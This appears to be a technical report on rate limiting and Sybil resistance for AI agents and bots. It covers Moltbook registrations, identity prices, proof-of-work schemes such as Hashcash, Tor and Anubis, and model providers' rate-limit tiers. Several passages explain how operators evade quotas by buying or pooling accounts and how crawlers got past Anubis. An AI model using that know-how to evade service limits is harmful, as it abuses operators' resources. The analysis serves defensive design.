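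The developers tested the proxy in seven scenarios with simulated agents and a simulated model service. In the scenario with five agents, none failed, whether or not they used the proxy. In the other six, which had 10 to 50 agents, 73 to 100 percent of agents failed without the proxy and 0 to 18 percent failed with it. Runs with the proxy took longer, partly because most agents in the runs without it failed early.

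To find out which parts mattered, the developers repeated the 11-agent scenario with different parts switched off.

| Version of the proxy | Agents that failed, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| Complete | 0 |
| Without the TCP-style rule | 1 |
| Without retries | 7 |
| Only a cap on simultaneous calls | 9 |

The retries clearly made the most difference. The evidence for the TCP-style rule is weak, because switching it off lost one agent, while the complete proxy lost two of 11 agents (18 percent) in the main test of the same scenario. The scenario also included random errors unrelated to load, which retries can fix but slowing down can't.

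The simulated agents stopped at the first error they couldn't recover from, so the tests compare the proxy with agents that never retry. The developers argue that agents retrying separately would all retry at the same time and hit the limit again, but they didn't test agents that use random delays. Their tests with real models used only two local servers, which queue requests themselves. No agents failed in the final runs, with or without the proxy, so these tests mainly showed that the proxy adds less than 3 milliseconds per request.

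A scheduler like this helps agents finish their work, which gives users a reason to install it. But it can also keep a runaway loop going by quietly retrying a message whose refusal would have ended the exchange. To control this, *HiveMind* also gives each agent a token budget. The proxy warns the agent at 85 percent of the budget, and at 100 percent it saves the agent's state and stops it.

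## Deciding who counts as one sender

Rate limiters count senders by account, access key or IP address, but an operator usually wants to limit the principal, meaning the person or organisation responsible for one or more agents. A quota on each account does little to limit a principal that can easily open more accounts.

### Why a service can't count strangers

Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, asked how a computer could tell whether two remote strangers were two separate parties. The computer receives only messages from them, so without outside help they can prove they are separate only by doing something that one party couldn't do alone.

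Suppose a service asks each applicant to show that it has a certain amount of storage or computing power. The requirement has to be low enough for the weakest honest applicant to meet. A party with 50 times that applicant's resources can then pass as 50 applicants.

Even that ceiling holds only if everyone takes the test at the same moment. Otherwise a party can reuse the same resources to pass one test after another and collect any number of identities. Checks at sign-up have this weakness because applicants arrive one at a time. *Human Challenge Oracle* (2026) criticises CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to tell people from programs, for the same reason. It proposes repeated tasks that need a person, so that each extra identity takes human time in every period. But an agent that runs overnight would need somebody awake to do them.

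Vouching doesn't solve the problem either. If a newcomer needs the support of five existing members, a party that gets five identities accepted can use them to vouch for as many more as it likes.

Douceur concluded that only a central authority that certifies identities can rule out Sybil attacks in a large system. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* found that certification was the remedy researchers cited most often. Certification depends on the authority giving each party exactly one identity, and Douceur offered no method for ensuring that.

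Operators sometimes rely on such an authority without noticing. For example, a rate limit on each IP address depends on the organisations that allocate addresses. Douceur warned that unrelated changes can break this kind of protection, citing a proposed privacy feature for IPv6, the newer form of internet address.

### What cheap names cost honest newcomers

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied what happens when people can shed a bad reputation by taking a new name. In their model, strangers meet in pairs and each can cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gains 1. If one cheats, the cheat gains 2 and the other loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything.

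If names are permanent, everyone can punish a known cheat, so participants do better by cooperating. But if anyone can easily take a new name, a cheat can return in the next round as a newcomer. The group can prevent this by treating newcomers badly at first, so that a cheat has more to lose by starting again. Friedman and Resnick call this "paying dues".

They proved that in a large group where people occasionally make mistakes, no other stable arrangement does much better. The loss, as a share of the full benefit of cooperation, is about

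```
a / (2 - a)
```

where a is the fraction of players who leave and are replaced in each round. If a tenth leave, the loss is about 5 percent. The result holds when a is below 0.3. Much of the cost falls on newcomers who have done nothing wrong, because nobody can distinguish them from returning cheats.

### The price of a message from an extra account

An operator can estimate how much it costs to evade a quota. Suppose an identity costs c dollars, its quota is q messages a day, and it lasts T days before the service closes it. Someone who uses the whole quota pays

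```
c / (q * T)   dollars per message
```

If an identity costs c = $0.10 and can send q = 100 messages in each of T = 10 periods, each message costs $0.0001. If the identity costs $10, each message costs $0.01. Splitting traffic across accounts is profitable as long as a message is worth more than it costs.

For example, if one in 10,000 spam messages leads to a sale with a profit of $10, each message is worth $0.001. An account that sends 100 messages a day for ten days then earns the spammer $1, which is ten times the price of a ten-cent account but less than the price of a $10 one. Sending a million messages a day would take 10,000 of the ten-cent accounts, which would cost $1,000 every ten days.

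A language model quota can be worth far more than the identity used to claim it. If a free account came with 50,000 tokens a day, at $10 per million tokens, ten days of use would be worth $5, or fifty times the price of a ten-cent identity.

Prices for real accounts are easy to find. Most platforms text a code to a phone number before they open an account, and vendors sell the use of numbers that can receive the codes. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks these prices daily for more than 500 platforms. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives averages for the year to July 2025. The last column below applies the quota and lifetime from the example, not the platforms' own.

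| Verification bought | Average price | Price per message at 100 a day for 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, worldwide | $0.08 | $0.00008 |
| X or Instagram, worldwide | $0.10 | $0.0001 |
| Telegram, worldwide | $0.89 | $0.0009 |
| WhatsApp, worldwide | $1.02 | $0.001 |
| All platforms, United Kingdom | $0.10 | $0.0001 |
| All platforms, United States | $0.26 | $0.0003 |
| All platforms, Japan | $4.93 | $0.005 |

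These prices cover only the text message, and not every purchase works. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large vendor's numbers worked 21 percent of the time and another's more than 90 percent. At 21 percent, a buyer who is charged for failures pays for an average of nearly five attempts per verified account.

Japan's high price reflects the cost of SIM cards and rules that require photo identification. But a platform that accepts phone numbers from any country gets little benefit from those rules, because buyers can choose numbers from a cheaper country.

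Under the formula, the operator can also make evasion more expensive in three ways. Halving the quota doubles the price, but it also halves what every honest account may send. Finding bought accounts in five days instead of ten also doubles the price, and it harms honest users only when the service suspends them by mistake. Raising c puts a cost on everyone who joins.

A high price per message may not stop an attacker who hijacks other people's agents and uses their quotas without paying for new identities.

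### How many people were behind Moltbook's agents

Moltbook, the social network for agents, opened in January 2026 with almost no check on registrations. In *Hacking Moltbook*, the cloud security company Wiz describes finding the site's database open to anyone. It contained 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 human owners, or 88 agents per owner. Registration had no rate limit, so a simple loop could create millions of agents.

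Gal Nagli, a researcher at Wiz, had tested this. eWeek's *Inside Moltbook* cites a post in which Nagli reported registering 500,000 accounts with a single agent. *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) gives the number as one million. *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Nagli's estimate that registering a million accounts would take minutes.

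Whichever figure is right, one test may account for a large part of the total. If Wiz's count included Nagli's agents, excluding them lowers the average from 88 agents per owner to about 59 with the lower figure, or 29 with the higher one.

*Form Without Function*, a University of Passau study by Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), seems to contradict Wiz. The researchers collected Moltbook profiles until 9 March and found 106,916 X accounts linked to agents. All but eight of these accounts had exactly one agent. The researchers concluded that the site had no bot farms and that each agent had its own human operator.

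The two studies measure different things. Anyone could register an agent with one request and no login, and a person was then supposed to verify it by email and a post on X. An unverified agent would add to Wiz's count of 1.5 million agents but not to its count of owners, and it would have no X account for the Passau researchers to find. The Passau researchers' data collection also ran more than five weeks longer, while new agents kept arriving.

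| What researchers counted on Moltbook | Number | What the number leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 1.5 million | Whether anyone ever used them |
| Owners in the database | About 17,000 | Who made the agents that nobody claimed |
| Agents that posted or commented | About 185,000 | Who ran them |
| X accounts linked to agents | 106,916 | How many people held several X accounts |

*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) reports that about 12 percent of registered agents were active. Most of the 1.5 million therefore used none of their quotas for posts and comments, though an operator could have activated them later.

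None of these numbers is a count of people. An operator with 50 X accounts would look like 50 independent owners in the Passau data, and phone checks for those accounts would cost $5 at ten cents each. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 71 percent of the linked accounts had a default picture and no description, and that the median account had no followers. Bought accounts often look like that, as do accounts that people open only to verify an agent, so the data can't rule out bot farms.

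*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) provides some direct evidence of coordination. It found that four accounts had written 131,399 comments, 32 percent of the total, almost all on 5 February. When two or more of them commented on the same post, the typical gap was 12 seconds, which Li took as a sign of one operator running a script. Yet the four accounts' comments were more varied than those of ordinary accounts, which Li says could mean either several operators or one who deliberately varied the prompts. A limiter that counts accounts would have given them four quotas either way.

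### Shared keys and pooled keys

When many agents share one key, the limiter counts too few senders and refuses legitimate work. If one operator pools several keys to combine their quotas, the limiter counts too many senders and allows more traffic than the service intended.

*I blamed the agents for my rate limit* (PHP Boy Scout, 2026) describes a typical shared-key problem. A programmer had more than twenty agent sessions working under one personal account on GitLab, a code-hosting site. GitLab had just lowered the limits on its free plan, and the account kept exceeding its limit of 100 requests a minute. The programmer assumed the agents were responsible and began giving each type of agent its own account.

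The agents had been idle all night, but the refusals continued the next morning. Measurements every ten seconds showed the count jump from 9 requests to 78 in a single interval, just as the programmer was opening pages to review the agents' work. Loading each page took an estimated 25 to 35 requests, so four pages could use up the minute's quota. The measurements used another 6 percent of it.

Because everyone shared one key, the limiter could not show which user was responsible. A shared key also makes it hard to stop a runaway loop, because suspending the key shuts down the healthy agents as well as the faulty one.

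Separate accounts solve that problem, and the programmer still thought they were worth having to tell the agents apart. But if the service limits each account separately, twenty accounts get twenty quotas. To the service, a person who splits a shared key for good reasons looks the same as one who pools keys to evade a limit.

Pooled keys make suspension less effective. If a service blocks one of 50 keys, the operator loses 2 percent of the total quota and moves the work to the other 49. A runaway program that switches keys after each refusal would keep going until it had used up every key's quota.

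An operator can avoid both errors by giving each agent its own key and setting a shared quota for all of a principal's keys. The operator can then see which agent is sending too much, and a principal can't raise its total limit by opening another key. This works only if the service can tell which keys belong to the same principal.

### Grouping accounts by principal

When principals don't say which accounts are theirs, a service can look for signs that several accounts belong to the same principal. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examines ERC-8004, a system of public registries for agents on blockchains (shared public ledgers). Most registered identities were placeholders, not working agents. All three blockchains in the study showed widespread signs that people had used many wallets to manipulate agents' ratings.

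The registry stops owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can get around this by funding a new wallet. The paper recommends grouping wallets that received money from the same source and capping each group's influence. A rate limiter could similarly group accounts by payment card or company login.

Grouping accounts by payment and login data can wrongly combine strangers who share a funding source, and it can miss a careful operator who funds each account separately. The service also has to collect that data, which shows it which agents belong to the same operator. A company may not want a competitor that runs the service to know this.

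In *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) recommend binding each agent to a verified human principal, so that other agents can recognise when several identities have the same owner. They also suggest using statistics to detect accounts that behave alike. Binding would stop owners from raising their rate limit by opening more accounts, but newcomers would have to prove who they are before sending anything.

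Equal quotas for principals would also be unfair because a hospital with thousands of staff would get the same quota as a hobbyist with one agent. If the service gives the hospital a larger quota because of its size, it has to verify the size too, or a hobbyist could get the same quota by claiming to be a hospital.

### Slow starts and deposits

A service can give new accounts a low quota, as Moltbook did in February 2026 when it set caps for an agent's first 24 hours. This requires no personal information, but it delays honest newcomers.

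Suppose new accounts may send 5 messages a day for the first week and 100 a day after that. With this slow start, a ten-cent account can send 7 × 5 + 3 × 100 = 335 messages in ten days instead of 1,000, which raises the price per message from $0.0001 to $0.0003. If the service closes the account after seven days, the account can send only 35 messages, at about $0.003 each, which is 20 times the price without a slow start. If the account lasts 100 days, the slow start removes only 665 of 10,000 messages. A slow start therefore works well only if the service finds bad accounts quickly.

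Patient operators can also open accounts in advance and let them age. The service can require some normal activity before it raises the quota, but agents can produce normal-looking activity with little effort.

Many agents exist for only an hour, so a week of low quotas for each new agent would make them useless. The waiting period should apply to the principal instead, so an established company's new agents can work at full speed immediately.

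Friedman and Resnick found that starting newcomers on low-stakes dealings is less efficient than having them pay dues to established members. Low-stakes dealings waste opportunities for both sides, whereas dues transfer value from one side to the other. A rate limit on newcomers is similarly wasteful when the service is quiet, because nobody benefits from the capacity they are denied, but established senders can use that capacity when the service is busy.

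An entry fee is a simpler form of dues, but people who send few messages pay more per message. With a $10 fee, an evader who uses a full quota of 1,000 messages pays one cent per message, while an honest user who sends ten pays a dollar per message. Friedman and Resnick also show that a single fee may not work for both rich and poor users. If a dollar matters a hundred times as much to poor users as to rich ones, a fee high enough to deter the rich from cheating keeps the poor out.

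A deposit costs honest users less, because they get it back when they leave. An evader who puts down $10 and has an even chance of losing it expects to lose $5, or half a cent per message over 1,000 messages. Users have to trust whoever decides when a deposit is forfeited. Honest users also need the $10 up front, and requiring a deposit for each agent would tie up $10,000 for a company with a thousand agents. Some blockchain systems hold similar deposits, called stake.

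### Signed agent identity

Web Bot Auth lets automated clients sign their web requests. A signature shows that the request came from whoever holds a particular secret key, so an impostor can't use up a known agent's quota or damage its reputation. The signature also gives the limiter a label that stays the same when the agent changes its IP address.

The signature identifies the machine, not the person responsible for it. Unless an issuer limits how many keys each principal can have, an operator can make a thousand keys and sign with all of them, so signing alone does not raise c.

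Reid and colleagues recommend that companies use Web Bot Auth and similar markers, but point out that adoption is voluntary and no widely trusted issuer of agent identities exists. They compare the situation with website security before Let's Encrypt began issuing free certificates automatically. Commercial platforms can issue identities to their own agents, but people who run agents on their own computers have no comparable issuer. If services accepted only signatures from large platforms, they would exclude these people even if their agents behaved well.

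Withdrawing an identity is also difficult. Without a central provider that stays in contact with every service, an issuer can't reliably announce that a credential is no longer valid. Current systems instead make credentials expire quickly, which is awkward for agents that run for months.

### Proof that a person is behind the agent

A personhood credential shows that its holder is a human who has no other credential from the same issuer. World ID, for example, uses a biometric check to limit each person to one. This can prevent one person from enrolling a thousand times, which requiring a phone number can't.

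Agents can't obtain such credentials for themselves. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) explains that the idea doesn't carry over to agents because they have no body to check and an operator can copy them at almost no cost. The paper suggests deposits or statements from operators as possible substitutes. A service can also let people authorise agents under their own credentials and count all messages from one person's agents against a single quota.

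*Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that the protection fails if holders can resell or share their credentials, or if automated agents can generate them. When there is a market for credentials, the rental price replaces c in the formula. If a credential rents for $2 per ten days and has a quota of 100 messages a day, an operator who uses the full quota pays a fifth of a cent per message.

Privacy is the main objection. *Clear Human Web* (2026) cites earlier research arguing that an authority could easily control Sybil attacks by checking government-issued numbers, but that requests for sensitive information scare users away. Establishing one authority that everyone in the world trusts would also be hard. People who lack accepted documents, can't complete a biometric scan or refuse to give one would lose access regardless of their behaviour.

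### Anonymous credentials with a quota

A cryptographic method called a blind signature can hide which person a credential belongs to. Friedman and Resnick explained it with an envelope and carbon paper.

Ann writes a new name on a sheet of paper, seals it in an envelope with carbon paper and signs the outside. The issuer checks her signature, confirms that she hasn't asked before and signs the envelope too. The carbon paper copies the issuer's signature onto the sheet inside. Ann takes out the sheet and shows it to a website, which can verify the issuer's signature. The issuer has never seen the new name, and the website never learns that it belongs to Ann.

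Friedman and Resnick proposed giving each person one trusted name per community. A member who misbehaved could not return under another trusted name, so the community would no longer have to be suspicious of newcomers.

To enforce a rate limit, the issuer can instead sign a fixed number of single-use tokens. Ann might get 100 a day, and the website would accept one with each message and keep a list of those already used. Extensions to Privacy Pass, a system for anonymous tokens, enforce a quota for each user. *Clear Human Web* proposes tokens that a person vouches for, with a fixed number per website and period. An agent that Ann vouches for uses her quota, and its tokens show the website only that some person is behind it. Ann's own browsing could then use up the tokens her agents need, as the programmer's browsing did on GitLab.

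Anonymity protects Ann from the website, but the issuer still has to know that she is one person. If she requests a name and uses it a second later, an issuer that watches the website can guess from the timing that the name is hers, so Friedman and Resnick advise waiting a random time before using it.

Single-use tokens make it harder to deal with repeated abuse, because a website can't tell that today's offender is the same person as yesterday's. *Clear Human Web* describes two earlier systems that address this. Nymble can block an anonymous user without learning the user's address, and SyRA gives each person one lasting pseudonym per website, which nobody can link to their pseudonyms elsewhere. Both assume an issuer has already checked the person.

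People could also give or sell their tokens. An operator who collected 100 tokens a day from each of 50 people could send 5,000 messages a day, and the anonymity would make this harder to detect.

| Remedy | Cost in privacy | Who may lose access | Burden on honest newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quota for each principal | The service learns which agents belong together | People who can't prove who they are | An identity check |
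| Slow start | Little | Agents that exist only briefly | A low quota at first |
| Deposit | Payment may reveal the sender | People who can't spare the money | Money tied up |
| Signed agent identity | Services can track the agent by its key | Operators without an accepted issuer | Setting up keys |
| Personhood credential | The issuer may hold biometric or official data | People who can't or won't enrol | Enrolment, perhaps in person |
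| Anonymous credential | The issuer knows the person, but websites don't | The same people | Enrolment and special software |

### Matching the check to the quota

A service can give a small quota to anyone with a phone number and a larger one to those who pass a stricter check. Newcomers can then start at once and prove more about themselves only if they need to send more.

Suppose a basic account can send 5 messages a day, and sending 100 a day requires a credential that costs $10 to obtain dishonestly. If accounts last ten days, a basic account bought for $0.10 can send 50 messages at $0.002 each, while messages under the larger quota cost $0.01 each. The spammer whose messages are worth $0.001 each would lose money with either account, but an attacker whose messages are worth $0.05 each would still profit. The service would therefore need a stricter check for the actions that make a message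 so valuable, such as payments or access to private data.

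## Charging computation for each message

Quotas work poorly when a service can't tell which accounts belong to the same principal. Proof of work avoids this problem by requiring the sender to complete a computation before the recipient accepts each message. Opening more accounts doesn't reduce the computation each message requires.

### The puzzle and the check

Dwork and Naor (1992), in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, proposed that the sender of an email should first compute a function that is "moderately hard, but not intractable". Adam Back later invented a simpler version, Hashcash, independently. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a fixed-length number that nobody can predict without computing it. The sender hashes the recipient's address, the time and a counter, and keeps changing the counter until the result begins with k zero bits:

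```
counter = 0
while hash(address, time, counter) does not begin with k zero bits:
    counter = counter + 1
send the message with the time and counter attached
```

Each try has one chance in 2^k of success, so a solution takes 2^k tries on average. The recipient needs only one hash to check it, as *What is proof-of-work?* (2018) points out. The puzzle includes the recipient's address, so a spammer can't reuse one solution for many recipients. It also includes the time, so a recipient can reject old solutions.

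With k = 24, the average is about 16.8 million hashes, which take 1.7 seconds on a computer that does 10 million a second, and each extra bit doubles the work. About one message in 20 takes more than three times the average.

A puzzle limits how many messages a computer can send, much as a token bucket does. The refill rate r is the computer's hashes per second divided by 2^k, here 0.6 messages a second. The burst size depends on how long solutions stay valid. If recipients accept solutions up to an hour old, a sender can solve puzzles for an hour and then send about 2,100 messages at once.

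Specialised hardware makes the delay negligible. At 10 billion hashes a second, it solves a 24-bit puzzle in 1.7 milliseconds. Adding ten bits would raise that to 1.7 seconds, but the ordinary computer would then need almost half an hour per message.

Memory-hard puzzles make the sender read from random places in a large memory. This narrows the gap because memory speeds differ less between machines than processor speeds do. Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, give the example of a puzzle that takes ten seconds on a fast PC of the time and an hour or more on a handheld Palm Pilot. The best memory-hard puzzles had a gap of only four to one.

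### Looking for one price that stops spam

Laurie and Clayton calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be if every email carried one. They assumed that a spammer's computer cost $1 a day to run and that the spammer wanted to earn another $1 from it. Spammers had once charged as much as 0.1 cents per email. At that price, a computer has to send 2,000 emails a day to bring in that $2, so the puzzle must take at least 43 seconds to make the business unattractive.

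An average computer sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, not counting mailing lists. This leaves ordinary senders an eightfold margin, because spammers would buy fast machines and the factor of four reduces the apparent 33-fold margin.

Spammers also use other people's infected computers, which cost them almost nothing. If they had a million, keeping spam to 1 percent of legitimate email would mean limiting each computer to 250 emails a day. Each email would then need a puzzle that takes 346 seconds to solve, which would leave ordinary senders a margin of 4.

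Some people send much more email than average, so in records for about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider, the two margins would have left 0.6 and 1.6 percent unable to send all their email that day. Measured hourly, the puzzles would have inconvenienced 5 to 13 percent of customers, because a spammer's computer can solve puzzles all night while many people switch theirs on just before they write. Laurie and Clayton concluded that requiring the same amount of computation for every email was not viable.

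Back objected that the computation could be required only for a sender's first message to each recipient. Laurie (2004), in *3. Proof-of-work analysis*, replied that this might change the numbers but would add a lot of complications. This scheme would also do little against a runaway loop, since two agents that kept answering each other would do the computation once and then continue without it.

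### Prices that depend on reputation

Liu and Camp (2006), in *Proof of Work can Work*, accepted that requiring the same amount of computation from every sender fails, and proposed varying the amount with the sender's record. In their simpler model, a new internet address must do 350 seconds of computation for each of its first 14 emails and 10 seconds for each email after that. If a spam filter flags an email, the requirement returns to 350 seconds for the next 14.

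One simulation used a filter that catches 99 percent of spam and wrongly flags 1 percent of legitimate email. Sending an email required an average of 349 seconds of computation for spammers and 52 for honest senders. Most honest emails took 10 seconds, but each false alarm affected many later emails, so about one in eight took the full 350. Even so, an honest sender's computer could send about 1,660 emails a day, compared with about 250 for a spammer's.

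Much of the reduction in spam here comes from the filter. On Laurie and Clayton's figures for 2004, a filter that caught 99 percent of spam would cut it to about 2 percent of the volume of legitimate email, even without puzzles. The puzzles mainly make the filter's mistakes less harmful, since a wrongly flagged sender spends time on a puzzle instead of losing an email. But a reputation needs a lasting identity, so the recipient again has to decide who counts as one sender.

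### Tor's adjustable puzzles

The Tor network hides its users' IP addresses, so sites inside it, called onion services, can't set a limit for each address. *Introducing Proof-of-Work Defense for Onion Services* (pavel, 2023) announced a puzzle that stays off until a service is overloaded.

The service then publishes a random number for the puzzle and a suggested effort. Each visitor's Tor software solves the puzzle, and the service handles the requests with the most effort first. If the queue grows too long, the service drops the requests with the least effort. According to the Tor Project's *Proof Of Work (PoW) for Onion Services FAQ*, the service adjusts the suggested effort using a method inspired by TCP's additive increase and multiplicative decrease.

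The Tor Project's *Onion service proof-of-work* specifies a puzzle, Equi-X, designed to reduce the advantage that graphics chips have over ordinary processors. The hardest version that the standard software will attempt takes about 40 seconds to solve on a fast desktop computer, 55 on an older one and 115 on a phone from 2018.

By default, a service accepts 250 requests a second from the queue. To shut out every ordinary visitor, an attacker would have to send 250 requests every second, each backed by more computation than an ordinary visitor's maximum. If each request took 40 seconds to compute, that would keep about 10,000 fast desktop computers busy.

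An attacker might use infected machines to solve the puzzles, and Laurie and Clayton expected this to happen unnoticed in the background. The Tor Project argues that owners notice a loud fan or a flat battery, and that criminals could use the processing power to mine cryptocurrency instead. Still, it designed its defence for small and medium attacks and expects to need other tools against a large botnet.

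Honest visitors can also drive up the amount of computation needed to get a response. If a news site publishes a very popular story, its readers compete with each other, and a reader's request times out if their computer does too little work.

There is little evidence that the defence works. The Tor Project tested it only on a small scale and notes that attacks that never happened are hard to measure. SecureDrop, a system through which sources send documents to journalists, still turns it on by default in new installations, and SecureDrop's *Tor Proof-of-Work Defense on the Source Interface* recommends it.

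In *Onions Got Puzzled*, Lee, Kim and Kang (2025) found a weakness in Tor's adjustable puzzle difficulty. According to a summary by Lantern, the mechanism can either stop attackers from inflating the difficulty or prevent congestion, but not both. The Tor Project has acknowledged the problem.

The theory is more encouraging when the server can adjust how much computation it requires for each message. *Bankrupting DoS Attackers* (Chakraborty, Islam and colleagues, 2022) proves that a server can set this amount so that, as an attack grows, the defenders' work grows more slowly than the attacker's. The server needs a reasonably accurate estimate of honest traffic, which may be hard to get when identical agents all act at once.

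### Anubis and the crawlers

Anubis is a program that makes a visitor's computer solve a puzzle before it can load a website. Its purpose is to keep out crawlers, which copy pages in bulk, often for AI companies. The default puzzle is to find a hash that starts with 16 zero bits, which takes 65,536 attempts on average, and one solution admits a visitor for a week. Techaro's *Making sure you're not a bot!*, the notice shown to waiting visitors, describes this load as negligible for one person and expensive for a mass crawler. It also calls Anubis a "good enough" placeholder until better ways to identify crawlers are ready.

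Website operators reported relief at first. In March 2025, Slashdot cited figures from an administrator at GNOME, a free software project, showing that only about 3.2 percent of requests got past the puzzle. Brucker (2025), in *More attacks by dump AI-bots*, described using Anubis "with quite some success" but predicted that crawlers would learn to solve the puzzles once enough sites used them.

Anubis puzzles never required much computation. Ormandy (2025), in *Anubis*, measured about two million hashes a second on a free cloud computer, enough to solve a default puzzle in 0.03 seconds. Ormandy estimated that 11,508 websites used Anubis, and at that speed a crawler could get a week's access to all of them in about six minutes.

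In August 2025 the code-hosting site Codeberg reported that crawlers seemed to have learned to solve Anubis's puzzles. A year later, Ryabitsev-Prime, an administrator at kernel.org, which hosts the Linux source code, reported that crawlers were solving a puzzle 16 times as hard as the default. Anubis and request analysis together removed about 45 percent of traffic, but about seven million crawler requests a day still got through, and crawlers took up roughly a third of the servers' processing capacity.

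The harder puzzle takes half a second to solve on Ormandy's free machine. Even if kernel.org required a new solution for every request, 41 such machines could solve enough puzzles for seven million requests a day.

Some crawlers get in without solving a challenge. In August 2026 Magnus Viernickel, who helps run the code-hosting site for a Haskell compiler, found that Anubis had not challenged a crawler called Lightpanda because Anubis's filter spelled the name with a capital P. The crawler had used 1.4 million IP addresses in about a day.

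Anubis probably owed most of its early success to requiring JavaScript, the language of programs inside web pages. *Block AI scrapers with Anubis* (Iaso, 2025), by the program's creator, explains that most crawlers couldn't run JavaScript and so couldn't attempt the puzzle. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) tested Anubis on their own websites. It stopped three simple download programs, probably helped by a check of the names they gave, but it stopped none of the three tools that control a real browser and none of the six web agents.

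### When messages already cost inference

Each message written by an agent built on a language model costs money for inference, the computing that the model does. At $10 per million tokens, reading 1,000 tokens and writing 200 would cost 1.2 cents. Solving a 24-bit puzzle on Laurie and Clayton's dollar-a-day computer costs about 0.002 cents, roughly 1/600 as much.

| Cost of one message | Computing time | Price |
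|---|---|---|
| Anubis's default puzzle, if solved every time | 0.03 seconds | $0.0000004 |
| 24-bit puzzle | 1.7 seconds | $0.00002 |
| Laurie and Clayton's puzzle against paid spammers | 43 seconds | $0.0005 |
| Their puzzle against infected computers | 346 seconds | $0.004 |
| Inference at $0.20 per million tokens | Varies | $0.00024 |
| Inference at $10 per million tokens | Varies | $0.012 |

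At $10 per million tokens, inference costs as much as a puzzle that takes 17 minutes to solve. Even with the cheaper model, inference costs 12 times as much as solving the 24-bit puzzle.

The computation needed for inference did not end Ash and Flux's conversation or the accounting agent's loop, so a puzzle needing much less would not have ended them either. It would only add delay. Two agents that each need ten seconds to reply would exchange about 7,400 messages a day instead of 8,640. A loop with R = 2 would still double every 11.7 seconds instead of every ten if each puzzle had its own processor. If all the agents shared one processor for their puzzles, it would limit them to about 36 messages a minute together.

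Puzzles have more effect on scripts, which use no language model and need very little computation to send a message. A script on one ordinary computer might send thousands of messages a second, but a 24-bit puzzle would limit it to the same 36 a minute.

Computational puzzles also suit registration, because an honest user registers once and can tolerate a long wait. At Moltbook, a loop could register a million agents in minutes. If each registration required a five-minute puzzle, one computer would need more than nine years. An attacker could rent thousands of computers to do the work for about $3,500, or a third of a cent per account, while a phone check costs ten cents or so. The puzzle would therefore stop pranksters more reliably than determined spammers.

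*Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026) proposes making language model inference the required computation. A service would send each client a report of several hundred words and a question about it, which a language model can answer easily and a simple script usually can't. Eight models answered 96.5 percent of the questions correctly, using an average of 1,647 tokens per answer and typically taking a few seconds. At $10 per million tokens, one answer costs 1.6 cents, more than the message in the example above costs.

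Two simple scripts answered 21 and 4 percent of the questions correctly. The better script would pass after about five attempts on average, each taking a few thousandths of a second, so the service would also need to limit attempts. Xu and Li suggest screening out questions that simple scripts can answer. They also point out that a client could use a model to pass once and then send everything else by script. If one answer admitted 1,000 messages, the cost would fall to 0.0016 cents per message, slightly less than with the 24-bit puzzle.

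### Old devices and electricity

Puzzles are hardest on people with slow devices. Fudzilla reported that opening a page on GNOME's code site from a phone could take two minutes. On computers that can't run the fast version of Tor's puzzle, solving it at maximum effort can take 13 to 26 minutes, and the connection may time out before then. Anubis also turns away people who disable JavaScript. Ormandy, who wasn't using a desktop browser, had to write a program to solve the puzzle before reading kernel.org.

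Puzzles can also use a lot of electricity. In 2004 people sent about 15 billion legitimate emails a day outside mailing lists. If each had needed a 43-second puzzle on a computer drawing 120 watts, the puzzles would have used about 900 megawatts around the clock, roughly the output of a large power station. Tor avoids most of this electricity use by turning its puzzle off when there is no overload, and the Tor Project expects that deterring attacks will save energy overall.

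The recipient gets nothing from all this computing. If senders paid the same amount in money, the recipient could spend it on more servers.

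## Selling higher limits to customers who spend more

Companies that sell access to language models give higher rate limits to customers with a longer record of paying. Since most agents run on these companies' models, the limits determine how much an operator's agents can do in a minute.

### How spending raises the limit

OpenAI's *Rate limits* describes three paid tiers: Build, Launch and Grow. A customer reaches them automatically once its total credit purchases reach $5, $100 and $500 respectively. The credit pays for ordinary use, so the threshold isn't a separate fee. For Astra, OpenAI's most capable model, Build allows 5,000 requests and 1 million tokens a minute. Grow allows three times as many requests (15,000) and 40 times as many tokens (40 million). For the cheaper Luna model, Grow allows 90 times as many tokens as Build.

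Each tier also has a monthly spending ceiling, from $500 at Build to $200,000 at Grow. OpenAI's *Compare models* lists its top model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Sending only input at the full rate, a Build customer would reach its ceiling in about an hour and a Grow customer in ten and a half hours. For agents that run all month, the ratio between the tiers' usage limits is therefore closer to 400, the ratio of their spending ceilings, than to 40, the ratio of their rate limits.

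The gap is smaller at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its *Rate limits* lists no spending threshold and says promotion to a higher tier depends on usage history and account standing. New customers may start below the lowest standard tier. Input cached from an earlier request doesn't count towards the limit, so a customer whose input is 80 percent cached can process five times the stated amount.

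Google's *Rate limits* also requires customers to wait before moving up a tier. A customer reaches Tier 2 after paying $100 and waiting three days from the first payment, and Tier 3 after paying $1,000 and waiting 30 days. Google also caps many customers' spending in any ten-minute period. Where that cap applies, a runaway loop in the top tier can cost at most $1,200 an hour.

| Provider | What moves a customer up | Lowest standard paid tier | Top published tier | Ratio |
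|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Astra | Total credit purchases | 1 million tokens a minute | 40 million | 40 |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 | Usage history and account standing | 2 million input tokens a minute | 10 million | 5 |
| Google, Gemini API | Total payments and time | $10 per ten minutes | $200 | 20 |

OpenAI and Anthropic set these limits per organisation, and Google sets them per project. All the agents in an organisation or project therefore share the same limit, and creating more access keys doesn't raise it.

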